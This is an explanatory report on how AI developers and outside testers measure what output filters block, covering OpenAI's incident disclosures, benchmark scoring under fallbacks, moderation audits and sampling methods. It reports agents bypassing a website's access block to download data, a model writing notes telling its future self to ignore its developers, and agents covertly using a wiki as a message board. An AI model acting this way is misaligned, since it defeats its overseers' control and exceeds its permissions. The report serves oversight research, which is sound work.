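In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing its own list. Its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. People inside the company had recognised the problem before any report reached the public.

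OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, but The Next Web objected that the company had signed the EU's code. The objection is only partly right, because the code's deadlines apply to serious harm and serious breaches, which leaves open how to handle misbehaviour that causes neither.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company now handles such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, but complex cases take longer. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the scheme is voluntary,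 so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself.

This test is broader than the legal ones because a case can qualify even if it caused no harm. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model wrote notes telling its future self to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. A blocked output could also qualify if it showed that a model was acting against its developers' intentions, but an employee would first have to notice it among all the other blocked outputs.

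By 16 October the list had 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them. The four newest happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September.

One of the four shows how a failure can pass through a check without anyone recognising it. A government website initially blocked an agent, but the agent got around the controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. An automated grader then marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging the behaviour. If the agent had given up after the first block, the event would have been a near miss and probably would not have made the list.

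The dates on the list are also poor evidence of a trend. The agents may have misbehaved more in May and June, or staff may have searched those months more thoroughly. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so the number of cases could rise simply because the company finds more of them. Many of the cases come from training and testing, so the list is even weaker evidence about responses to the public.

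### The case against reporting every block

Regulators could learn a lot by requiring developers to report every blocked response, but the most obvious objection is the volume of reports. A hypothetical service that wrote 10 million responses a day at World A's rates would block 278,000 of them. That is over 700 times the number of aviation reports NASA received per working day in 2017, which was about 378. At one minute per report, reviewing each day's blocked responses would take nearly 580 people working eight-hour days.

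Many of the reports would also be useless. In World A, 98,000 of the 278,000 daily blocks would be false positives. In World C, most blocks would be false positives, as they were in the Microsoft and Goodfire test. Reviewers who see mostly harmless text could easily overlook the few cases that matter.

More staff would help less with privacy. Pilots choose to write to NASA about their own flights, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. Chatbot users have not chosen to report their conversations, and a blocked conversation may be about self-harm, illness or sex. Removing a user's name may not protect their privacy if other details in the conversation identify them. A central collection of blocked text would also contain working instructions for some of the things the filters exist to prevent.

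These objections apply much less to totals. In the doubled-failure example, the warning came from two numbers, 27,800 and 47,600, which contain no information about any individual user. A developer could report such totals by category of harm, along with the share of a reviewed sample that was harmful, and describe only the most serious cases in full. Most aviation warnings also come from a small part of the reports collected. By September 2017, NASA had issued over 6,350 alert messages from more than 1,485,000 reports, or about one for every 230.

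Totals would still be hard to compare between companies, because their filters may block different text and they may count different units, such as requests or, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, sessions. Publishing totals could also make filters worse. If regulators treated a low count as a sign of a safe model, the easiest way for a company to improve its figures would be to raise its filter's threshold so that it blocks less.

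## What can users and outside evaluators see of what was removed?

Companies rarely publish totals of what their filters block, so outsiders mostly have to send a model their own questions and count what comes back. Several organisations did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They knew the correct answers, and they could usually tell from a notice or a log entry when a filter had acted. But they could not see what Fable 5 would have written without the filter, so they had to decide how to score the questions it didn't answer.

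### How to score a blocked question

*Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, got so many refusals in biology and cybersecurity that it turned on the fallback, which had Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compared the two sets. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score, the Vals Index, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

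A law firm could ignore this difference, because few of the tasks in the overall index triggered the filters. But a chemist using the API without a fallback would get correct answers to only 56% of questions like those in GPQA Diamond.

If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, they also give a range for the share of questions the filters diverted. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.56% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 another 37.62%. The other 6.82% of answers were wrong, and either model could have written them. The filters therefore diverted between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, and Fable 5 was right on 89% to 100% of those it answered.

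| Treatment of blocked questions | What the score measures | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Let the fallback answer them | What a user with fallback turned on gets | 93.18% |
| Count them as failures | How often Fable 5 itself delivers a correct answer | 55.56% |
| Leave them out | How accurate Fable 5 is on questions its filters allow | 89% to 100% |
| Remove the filters | What the underlying model can do | 94.1% |

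The last figure is Anthropic's own result for Claude Mythos 5, which outside testers could not use. It is within a point of the fallback score, so replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 lowered the score very little. The gap is small because GPQA Diamond is now easy for the best models, which is also why Anthropic plans to stop reporting the test.

The choice matters more on a hard test. In September 2026 Vals AI tested the next version, Fable 5.1, with two older models as fallbacks. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a fallback helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures. The lower score corresponds to 28 successes, so Fable 5.1 succeeded in 42% of the 67 tasks it did alone. A tester could accurately report 11%, 23% or 42% for the same model and test, depending on how the tasks with fallback help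 are counted.

Artificial Analysis (2026) included fallback answers in its scores, and Fable 5 ranked first on its index with 64.9. The testers saw a switch in 8% of tasks, while Anthropic's figure is under 5% of sessions. Both can be correct, because a test with many science questions will trigger the filters more often than ordinary use.

### Why untouched and diverted tasks are not comparable

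Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks with verifiable results. Its evaluators separated the tasks that Fable 5 worked on alone from those diverted partly or wholly to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 worked on alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall.

The filters may have lowered the pass rate on the diverted tasks by more or less than 5.2 percentage points, because they diverted tasks by subject, and the untouched tasks may have been easier or harder. If an unfiltered Fable 5 would have passed 30% of the diverted tasks, the filters lowered the pass rate by 12.4 points. They made no difference if it would have passed only 17.6%. Opus 4.8 also took over some tasks partway through, and continuing another model's work could have helped or hurt its performance.

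OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the untouched tasks and 24.0% on the full set, so the diverted tasks were probably not much harder for it than the others. They could still have been harder or easier for Fable 5, which has different strengths.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but an overall rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted only about 15%. If they had diverted 35%, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently. Counting refusals as failures would give a score of about 19% if the filters diverted 15% of tasks and about 15% if they diverted 35%.

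A fair comparison uses the same tasks with and without the filters. Anthropic did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that models carry out by typing commands:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the filters | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with the filters and fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The filters diverted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If the other attempts went as well as they would have without filters, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the diverted attempts, which scored about 18 points lower on average than they would have unfiltered. The filters also removed about 70% of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on this test. Some of the difference may be chance, but the tasks cannot explain it because they were the same.

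Some subjects have no Fable 5 result to compare. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks this kind of work, so the company published no separate score for Fable 5.

### What testers see of a blocked answer

Testers sometimes see part of the missing work. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (pieces of words). In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format used for single-cell gene activity. A biologist could check whether the analysis had started sensibly, but not whether the conclusion would have been right.

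The reason for a block can be harder to find. According to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, the API does not report why it declined the first attempt if a fallback then answers. However, the handover marker can include the category of harm, so what the API reports may depend on the software version. A tester who needs the reason for every block might therefore have to turn fallback off and accept that some answers will be missing.

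Filters can also change while a model keeps its name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and later re-released it with a stricter cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compared the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test:

| Part of the test | First release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Observability (debugging from records of a running system) | 69.67% | 50.33% |

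Mercor concluded that the re-release seemed to struggle with diagnosing faults rather than with building software. The model may have been as good at diagnosis as before, since a filter against hacking could easily flag debugging as an attack. On APEX-Agents, a test of general office work, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. Anyone who compares Fable 5 scores from different months needs to know which filters were running.

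Some evaluators could not run their tests at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its tests because Anthropic's data retention policy would have exposed its private questions.

### The safeguard that users could not see

In these tests, evaluators could at least find out that a filter had acted. They could not do so with Fable 5's original safeguard on frontier AI development, which covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips.

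The original system card, which Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes at length, said that Fable 5 would not switch models for these requests. Anthropic would instead limit its effectiveness with methods such as:

- changing the prompt before the model answers it;
- adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction;
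- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters, a method called PEFT.

Fable 5's normal answer never existed, so nobody could later retrieve it from storage and compare it with the weakened one.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (3 requests in every 10,000), from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those requests would all be about the same few subjects. If 10 in every 10,000 requests concerned frontier AI development (an invented figure), the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of them. A test of AI research skills could consist almost entirely of requests on these subjects.

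Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, objected that evaluators could no longer tell whether the model was unable to do a task or Anthropic had intervened. Suppose Fable 5 solves 40 of 100 tasks about training large models. It might be capable of solving only 40, or it might be capable of solving 60 but have lost 20 because the safeguard intervened on 50 of the tasks and cut its successes on them from 30 to 10.

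With a visible fallback, the evaluator in the second case would know that Fable 5 had solved 30 of the 50 tasks it did alone, so the unfiltered score could be anywhere from 30 to 80. With a hidden safeguard that only turns successes into failures, the unfiltered score could be anywhere from 40 to 100, but the evaluator would have no warning that the score of 40 might be too low.

Anthropic intervened because it feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company said it had hidden the intervention because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and making one robust enough to withstand that takes time.

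AI researchers reacted angrily. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

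Within two days of the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined its filters.

Evaluators were better off with the visible version, even if it blocked more. They can count marked blocks and calculate a range, but if even a few blocks are unmarked, any poor answer on the subject might be due to the filter. Anthropic's point about probing still has some merit, because each notice also helps people looking for a way past the filter.

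According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the weakening caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic compared to "answer thrashing", a problem it had seen in an earlier model. Anthropic therefore monitored the model for signs of apparent distress, and said that the launched version did not increase them. An evaluator might have noticed something odd in transcripts from the prototypes, but probably not in transcripts from the launched version.

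Anthropic's help page still lists a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks among the requests the company blocks. In September 2026, Vals AI ranked Fable 5.1 first on a test of autonomous AI research, with a score of 35.03%. Under the original policy, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether a hidden safeguard had lowered that score.

### Telling a block from a refusal

Most outside audits study the broader question of which subjects AI products decline to discuss. A refusal written by the model can look the same on screen as a notice from a filter. An auditor can tell them apart by checking a status code, testing the filter alone, or running a copy of the model without the company's filters.

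Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested filters alone. They sent text from seven datasets to five moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of nine identity groups, they calculated

speech suppression = false positive rate for text about the group / false positive rate for all text

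For example, if a filter flags 6% of acceptable text about disabled people and 4% of acceptable text overall, the score is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. Text about every group except straight people and Christians scored above 1. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hate.

No chatbot wrote anything during this audit, so every flag came from a filter. This also means the audit cannot show how much text chatbot users lose, which depends on what the chatbot would have written and what threshold its developer chose. The services made fewer mistakes on text typical of generative AI than on short comments from the internet. The audit is now mainly of historical interest because one of the five services, Perspective, is about to close.

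Some of the same researchers later built AI Watchman, a system that tracks changes over time by running the same tests every two weeks (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). The system collects Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to repeat it. It also sends the text to OpenAI's moderation service.

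This design avoids a problem that the Fable 5 testers had. Because the task is to repeat a known text, the auditors know exactly what a missing answer should have contained. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics. The system also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues noted that political events occurred at the same time, but they treat the timing as a reason to investigate, not proof of a cause.

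AI Watchman can only partly distinguish a filter's effects from a model's. A flag from the moderation service certainly comes from a filter. If GPT-5 refuses a text that the service allows, that service is probably not responsible, but the refusal could come from GPT-5 or from another filter that OpenAI does not offer to the public. When refusals rose, the auditors also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retrained a model or changed the system around it.

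In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether moderation differs between places and languages. They sent 15 models 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages from 12 locations, and collected over 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals as "hard" moderation and evasive, partial or misleading replies as "soft" moderation. Soft moderation appeared in 14.3% of replies in German contexts and 24.9% in Zulu ones.

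Moderation rates sometimes varied with the user's location even when the model and statements were the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's moderation rate for German political statements was 74% higher, in relative terms, for requests from India than for requests from Brazil. A model's weights don't depend on where the user is, so the difference suggests a cause outside the weights, such as a local filter or added instructions. It doesn't show which, and the companies could also have served different versions of the model in different places.

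The most useful comparison for separating the effects of filters from those of the model involved DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run without the company's servers. The downloaded version had a soft moderation rate 15.2% higher, in relative terms, than the version on DeepSeek's API. A company filter cannot have caused the downloaded version's evasive replies, so the model must have learned at least some of that behaviour in training. The comparison is less reliable if the two versions were not identical.

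Lipphardt and colleagues also found that moderated replies arrived faster than others and were about half as long, and concluded that companies filter at an early stage. These differences are weak evidence of early filtering, because a model that writes a one-line refusal also finishes quickly.

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Meta, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It kept the location fixed by sending every request from Australia, through services that Google and Microsoft run mainly in the United States. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

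The study could not separate the effects of filters from those of the models, and the board said it could not determine whether training data, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of the two caused the pattern. When asked for reasons, some models gave a policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote a critical flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The board warned that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour, and this also applies when a user asks a chatbot why it refused.

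### When the interface changes the answer

Fable 5's filters work differently in Anthropic's apps than in its API, but Anthropic has published the differences, so testers can account for them.

The differences are harder to explain for other products. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the website and the API. They collected all 400 responses in one week of October 2025, from the same place in California and with the same opening instruction. GPT-4o then judged which responses had been moderated, and a smaller classifier that the researchers had trained did the same:

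| Judge | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for Gemini | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, for ChatGPT | 18% | 13% |
| Trained classifier, for both products | 82% | 58% |

Both judges found more moderation on the websites, so the direction of the difference is fairly credible, but its size is not. The judges disagreed widely about how common moderation was, and the gap for ChatGPT in GPT-4o's judgments is only five statements. On moderation, the two AI judges that compared responses directly scored between 0.04 and 0.24 for agreement with the human judges, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every request to assess moderation.

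This comparison cannot separate the effects of a filter from those of the model either. A website can have an extra filter, but it can also add hidden instructions or use a different version of the model. Any of these could make its answers more cautious.

Testers can still compare the API with the website to see whether inactive safeguards might explain a chatbot's errors. Suppose a tester uses the API to ask a chatbot 100 questions about how to vote and gets 30 wrong answers. The developer replies that some safeguards may have been inactive there. If the website gives 28 wrong answers to the same questions, inactive safeguards can explain few of the errors. If it gives only 5, the developer's explanation is much more plausible, although the website might also have used a different version of the model.

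## How can a developer measure what its filter removes?

A developer can measure much more of what its filter removes than outside testers can, because it runs the filter, keeps the logs and can switch the filter off in a closed test. Outside testers usually have to guess. The safest methods use only records the developer already has, while the riskiest sends some flagged responses to real users. It makes sense to start with the records and use riskier methods only for what the records don't show.

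### Logging each intervention

A useful log entry for a blocked, rewritten or replaced response contains:

- the request and the original response, or whatever part of it the model wrote;
- the classifier's score for each category of harm, the threshold and the version of the filter;
- the text the user received and the model that wrote it.

A score is hard to interpret without the filter's version. If a developer raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, the filter will block a response scoring 0.82 before the change and deliver a similar one after it. Recording the version takes some care because a new rule may not reach every server at once. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and AI models from several vendors. The gateway reports the saved version of its rules separately from the version it is enforcing. It also saves every policy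 change together with an entry in a record that people can add to but not alter.

In World A, the invented example from earlier, a filter blocks 27,800 of a million responses, and 18,000 of those are harmful. With a good log, the developer can count the blocked responses but can't tell how many of them are harmful, because the log contains only the filter's own verdicts.

### Judging a random sample

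To estimate the second number, the developer can draw blocked responses at random and have people judge them. If n is the size of the sample and p is the share judged harmful, then

harmful blocks = number blocked × p

95% margin of error = number blocked × 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose reviewers judge 400 blocked responses in World A and find 259 harmful, or 64.75%. Applying that rate to all blocked responses gives an estimate of 18,000 harmful ones, plus or minus 1,300. At five minutes per response, the review takes about 33 hours.

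The true failure rate also depends on the harmful responses that the filter missed, which are much harder to count. In World A there are 2,000 of them among 972,200 delivered responses. A random sample of 400 would contain no harmful responses about 44% of the time. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 21, which gives an estimate of roughly 2,000 with a 95% interval from 1,300 to 3,100. To get within 10% of the right number, reviewers would have to read about 187,000 responses.

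Stratified sampling reduces the work. The developer divides the delivered responses into groups (strata) by classifier score, and samples the riskier group more heavily. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 missed responses scored just below the threshold:

| Delivered responses | Total | Harmful | Judged | Harmful ones found | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 22,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 144 | 11.1 |
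| All others | 950,000 | 400 | 8,000 | 3 | 118.75 |

The estimate is 144 × 11.1 + 3 × 118.75, or about 1,950, with a margin of error of roughly 490. A simple random sample of 10,000 has a margin of about 860 and would have to be three times as large to reduce that to 490. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where finding one more harmful response would add 119 to the estimate.

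*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) calls this kind of estimate the stratified human mean. The developer uses the scores only to choose which responses people read, so a poor classifier makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The paper also describes a version that uses the scores more directly. In its simplest form, the developer averages the scores of all the responses in a group, then adds the average difference between human judgement and score in the sample. This resembles prediction-powered inference, which failed when expensive houses were more likely to have labels. Here it can work because the developer chooses the sample at random within each group. The estimate is unbiased if the developer decides how strongly to apply the correction before seeing the human judgements.

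A developer can also give every response its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does this for content on a platform, using a risk score to set each item's probability p and then counting each sampled item 1/p times. Items without a score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can still be sampled. If selection favours high scores too strongly, a few heavily weighted items may dominate the estimate.

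Users' reactions are a weaker guide to harmful responses than closeness to the filter's threshold. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate its rules for model behaviour. In the table of invented figures, responses just below the threshold are about 170 times as likely to be harmful as the others.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The margins above assume that reviewers are always right. If they catch a share s of harmful responses and wrongly mark a share f of harmless ones, then

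share judged harmful = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Suppose s is 90% and f is 2%. Reviewers would judge 59% of World A's blocked responses harmful, instead of the true 64.75%, so the estimate would be about 9% too low. The error would be much larger for the simple sample of 10,000 delivered responses. Reviewers would find 19 of the 21 harmful responses but also mark about 200 harmless ones as harmful, so the filter would appear to miss ten times as many harmful responses as it does.

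The developer can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (share judged harmful − f) / (s − f)

For delivered responses, this correction works only if the developer knows f very precisely. If f were 2% and the developer believed it was 1.9%, the corrected figure would still be about 55% too high. It is better to have other experts check every response the first reviewers marked, which means rereading about 220 responses instead of 10,000. Both groups can still make the same mistake, especially on dual-use answers.

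Reviewers also need a standard that doesn't depend on the filter. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, and that in practice whatever the deployed classifier flags becomes the definition. A reviewer who can see the filter's decision may just agree with it, so it is safer to give reviewers a written policy and an unlabeled mix of blocked and delivered responses. The developer also needs to repeat the sampling, because a classifier becomes less accurate as its users and their requests change.

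### Who reads the text, and for how long

Reviewing blocked text carries risks even though none of it reaches the public. Some of it describes abuse or suicide, and reading it for hours can harm reviewers. Some contains instructions that few people should see. Small stratified samples and AI graders limit both problems, though people still need to check enough of the graders' verdicts to measure their errors. Only a few reviewers should handle the most dangerous subjects, but a small team is more likely to share blind spots.

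Users also have an interest in privacy. Anthropic says it will not use the traffic it keeps from its most capable models to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety. It logs all human access to the data and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Under such a policy, reviewers have to judge a sample within the month. The developer could keep their verdicts longer, but if it changed its definition of harm a year later, nobody could judge the same text again.

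Privacy rules can also bring back the selection problem. Suppose that 30% of World A's blocked responses come from customers whose text nobody may read, and that reviewers find 64.75% of the rest harmful. The harmful share of all blocked responses could then be anywhere from 45%, if none of the unread responses are harmful, to 75%, if all of them are. It would be risky to assume that the unread responses resemble the others, since people may choose the most private setting for their most sensitive questions.

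### Running a new filter silently

Before replacing a filter, a developer can run the new one in "shadow mode", where it scores every response but only the old filter affects what users see. The table shows an invented result for World A.

| | New filter would deliver | New filter would block |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter delivers | 958,200 | 14,000 |
| Old filter blocks | 1,800 | 26,000 |

The most useful group is the 14,000 responses that only the new filter would block. Users have already received them, so the developer can see whether they copied the answers, complained or kept working. Users never saw the 1,800 responses that the new filter would release, so the developer has no reactions to study. A silent run is therefore better for testing whether a stricter filter blocks too much than whether a looser one blocks enough. It also adds little where the old filter stopped a request before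 the model answered, because the new filter has no response to score.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example of an error that a silent run can prevent. A monitor for an AI agent looked for repeated text as a sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared, a mistake that would have recurred every day. The developer fixed it that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms during a 26-day test. That result is still compatible with a false alarm about every nine days, and because the monitor caught no fabrications, the test doesn't show that it would catch a real one.

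A count of silent flags can be misread because it includes both correct flags and mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic filter, run in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as a refusal rate on "harmless queries", which is accurate only if nearly every flag was a mistake. If 400 of the 500 flags in a million queries were correct, the rate for harmless queries would be about 0.01%. People have to judge the flagged queries to find out how many flags were correct.

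### Regenerating responses behind closed doors

If a filter stopped a request before the model wrote anything, the developer can send the stored request to the same model with the filter switched off. The developer can show the results only to reviewers. Running the request 20 times gives an estimate of how often the model would have answered harmfully.

OpenAI uses a similar technique to forecast how new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off stored ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. An AI grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the team compared the forecast rates with those in real use.

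The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. At that error, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce an estimate of 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. The team predicted this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and found it in 35.2.

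According to Williams and colleagues, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer that switches off its filter for a test therefore has to keep everything else the same, including the model's instructions and its access to other software. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would not change from the previous model, but they did better for 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

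OpenAI warns that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matters less for blocked requests, because a developer can regenerate responses to those requests alone, and harmful responses should be much more common among them. The choice of conversations is a bigger problem, because OpenAI left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models.

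Regeneration is more dangerous for agents, since an unfiltered agent with access to real systems could cause the damage that the filter was there to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the replies of the software the agent was using. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past replies, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge mistook it for the real run 11.6% of the time.

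Even in a chat, regeneration creates text that did not exist before. If a filter stops a request about a pathogen before the model answers, there is no answer to steal or leak. Generating answers to a thousand such requests could produce a file of harmful instructions, so for the most dangerous subjects a developer might reasonably generate only a few dozen, or none.

### Asking experts what would have happened

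Reviewers can judge a blocked response, but they can't observe what the user would have done with it. Doctors have the same difficulty when they withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts about 1,431 such patients, including some who had died of organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 36.2% of cases, all the experts put the chance below 1%. In 15.9%, all of them put it at 1% or more, and in the other 47.9%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

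The researchers checked the experts in two ways. Experts who saw 34 cases again at least a year later typically gave the same answers. Experts also reviewed 30 patients without knowing that they had recovered, and none put any of those patients' chances at 25% or less. Neither check shows whether the estimates were right for the patients who died. The experts knew those patients had died, and experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders.

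Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to train models that predict recovery. They didn't treat the guesses as facts, but added them as a separate term:

total loss = loss on known outcomes + λ × average squared distance from the experts' estimates

A larger λ makes the model follow the experts more closely. The results below are for three versions of the model. The second and third also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes. The Brier score measures errors in predicted probabilities. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

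| Training | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 41 points | 0.116 |
| Moderate use of experts | 12 points | 0.230 |
| Strong use of experts | 5 points | 0.407 |

All three versions ranked patients with known outcomes from most to least likely to recover almost equally well, so this common test would have hidden the differences. The last version agreed best with the experts, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were worse than always predicting 50%.

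A developer could ask biologists how likely a blocked answer was to work in the laboratory, and security engineers how likely a user was to misuse one. It should hide from them whether each answer was blocked, and mix in delivered answers whose results it knows. It should record the estimates in a separate column from real outcomes. Collecting estimates is also slow. Elmer and colleagues needed 1,032 hours for 4,381 estimates, or about 14 minutes each, so three estimates for each of 400 blocked answers would take about 280 hours.

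### Comparing filters of different strictness

Real reactions are better evidence than guesses, and a developer can get some by giving randomly chosen users a looser filter. In World C, which has a lower true failure rate than World A, the normal filter delivers 972,200 responses per million, 2,000 of them harmful. The looser one delivers 988,000, of which 5,000 are harmful. The harm rate among the responses that only the looser filter delivers is

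extra harmful responses delivered / extra responses delivered = 3,000 / 15,800 = 19%

Chen and colleagues derive this exact formula. It gave far too high an estimate of the model's overall failure rate, but it correctly describes the responses between the two thresholds. About 81% of the additional responses that the stricter filter removes are harmless, and the developer can now see how users react to them.

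The method requires random assignment and a filter that affects the recorded outcomes only by delivering or blocking responses. The second condition fails if people with the stricter filter rephrase their questions or leave, because the two groups soon stop sending the same requests. The developer can reduce this problem by comparing the groups early in the test and keeping everyone in the group they started in.

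Comparing the weeks before and after a threshold change is easier but much less reliable, because other things change too. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but they would also affect a before-and-after comparison.

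Comparisons between successive filters have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates of 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% for four Anthropic filters on real traffic. The fourth filter may have been stricter than the third, or it may have received riskier requests. The size of a reported drop also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.050% as an 87% drop from its original system's 0.38%, but it is a 32% drop from 0.073%, the rate for the company's newer implementation of that design.

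Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, but a comparison of their logs would also reflect differences between their users. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers working with the company on a security project, while anyone could use Fable 5. In an invented example, professionals find 80% of the model's unfiltered security answers useful and beginners find 50% useful. If all Mythos users are professionals, while the Fable users who ask about security are 90% beginners and 10% professionals, the rate in the Mythos logs will be 80%, but Fable users would have found only 53% of unfiltered answers useful.

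The difference in intentions is even harder to correct for. Vetted defenders probably misuse answers much less often than the public, so a low rate of misuse among Mythos users would be weak evidence of what Fable's filters prevent. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. If more qualified researchers applied than it could admit, it could choose among them by lottery and compare those admitted with those turned away. This would fairly test how much the filter hinders biologists' work, though only for the kind of biologist who applies.

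### Letting a few blocked responses through

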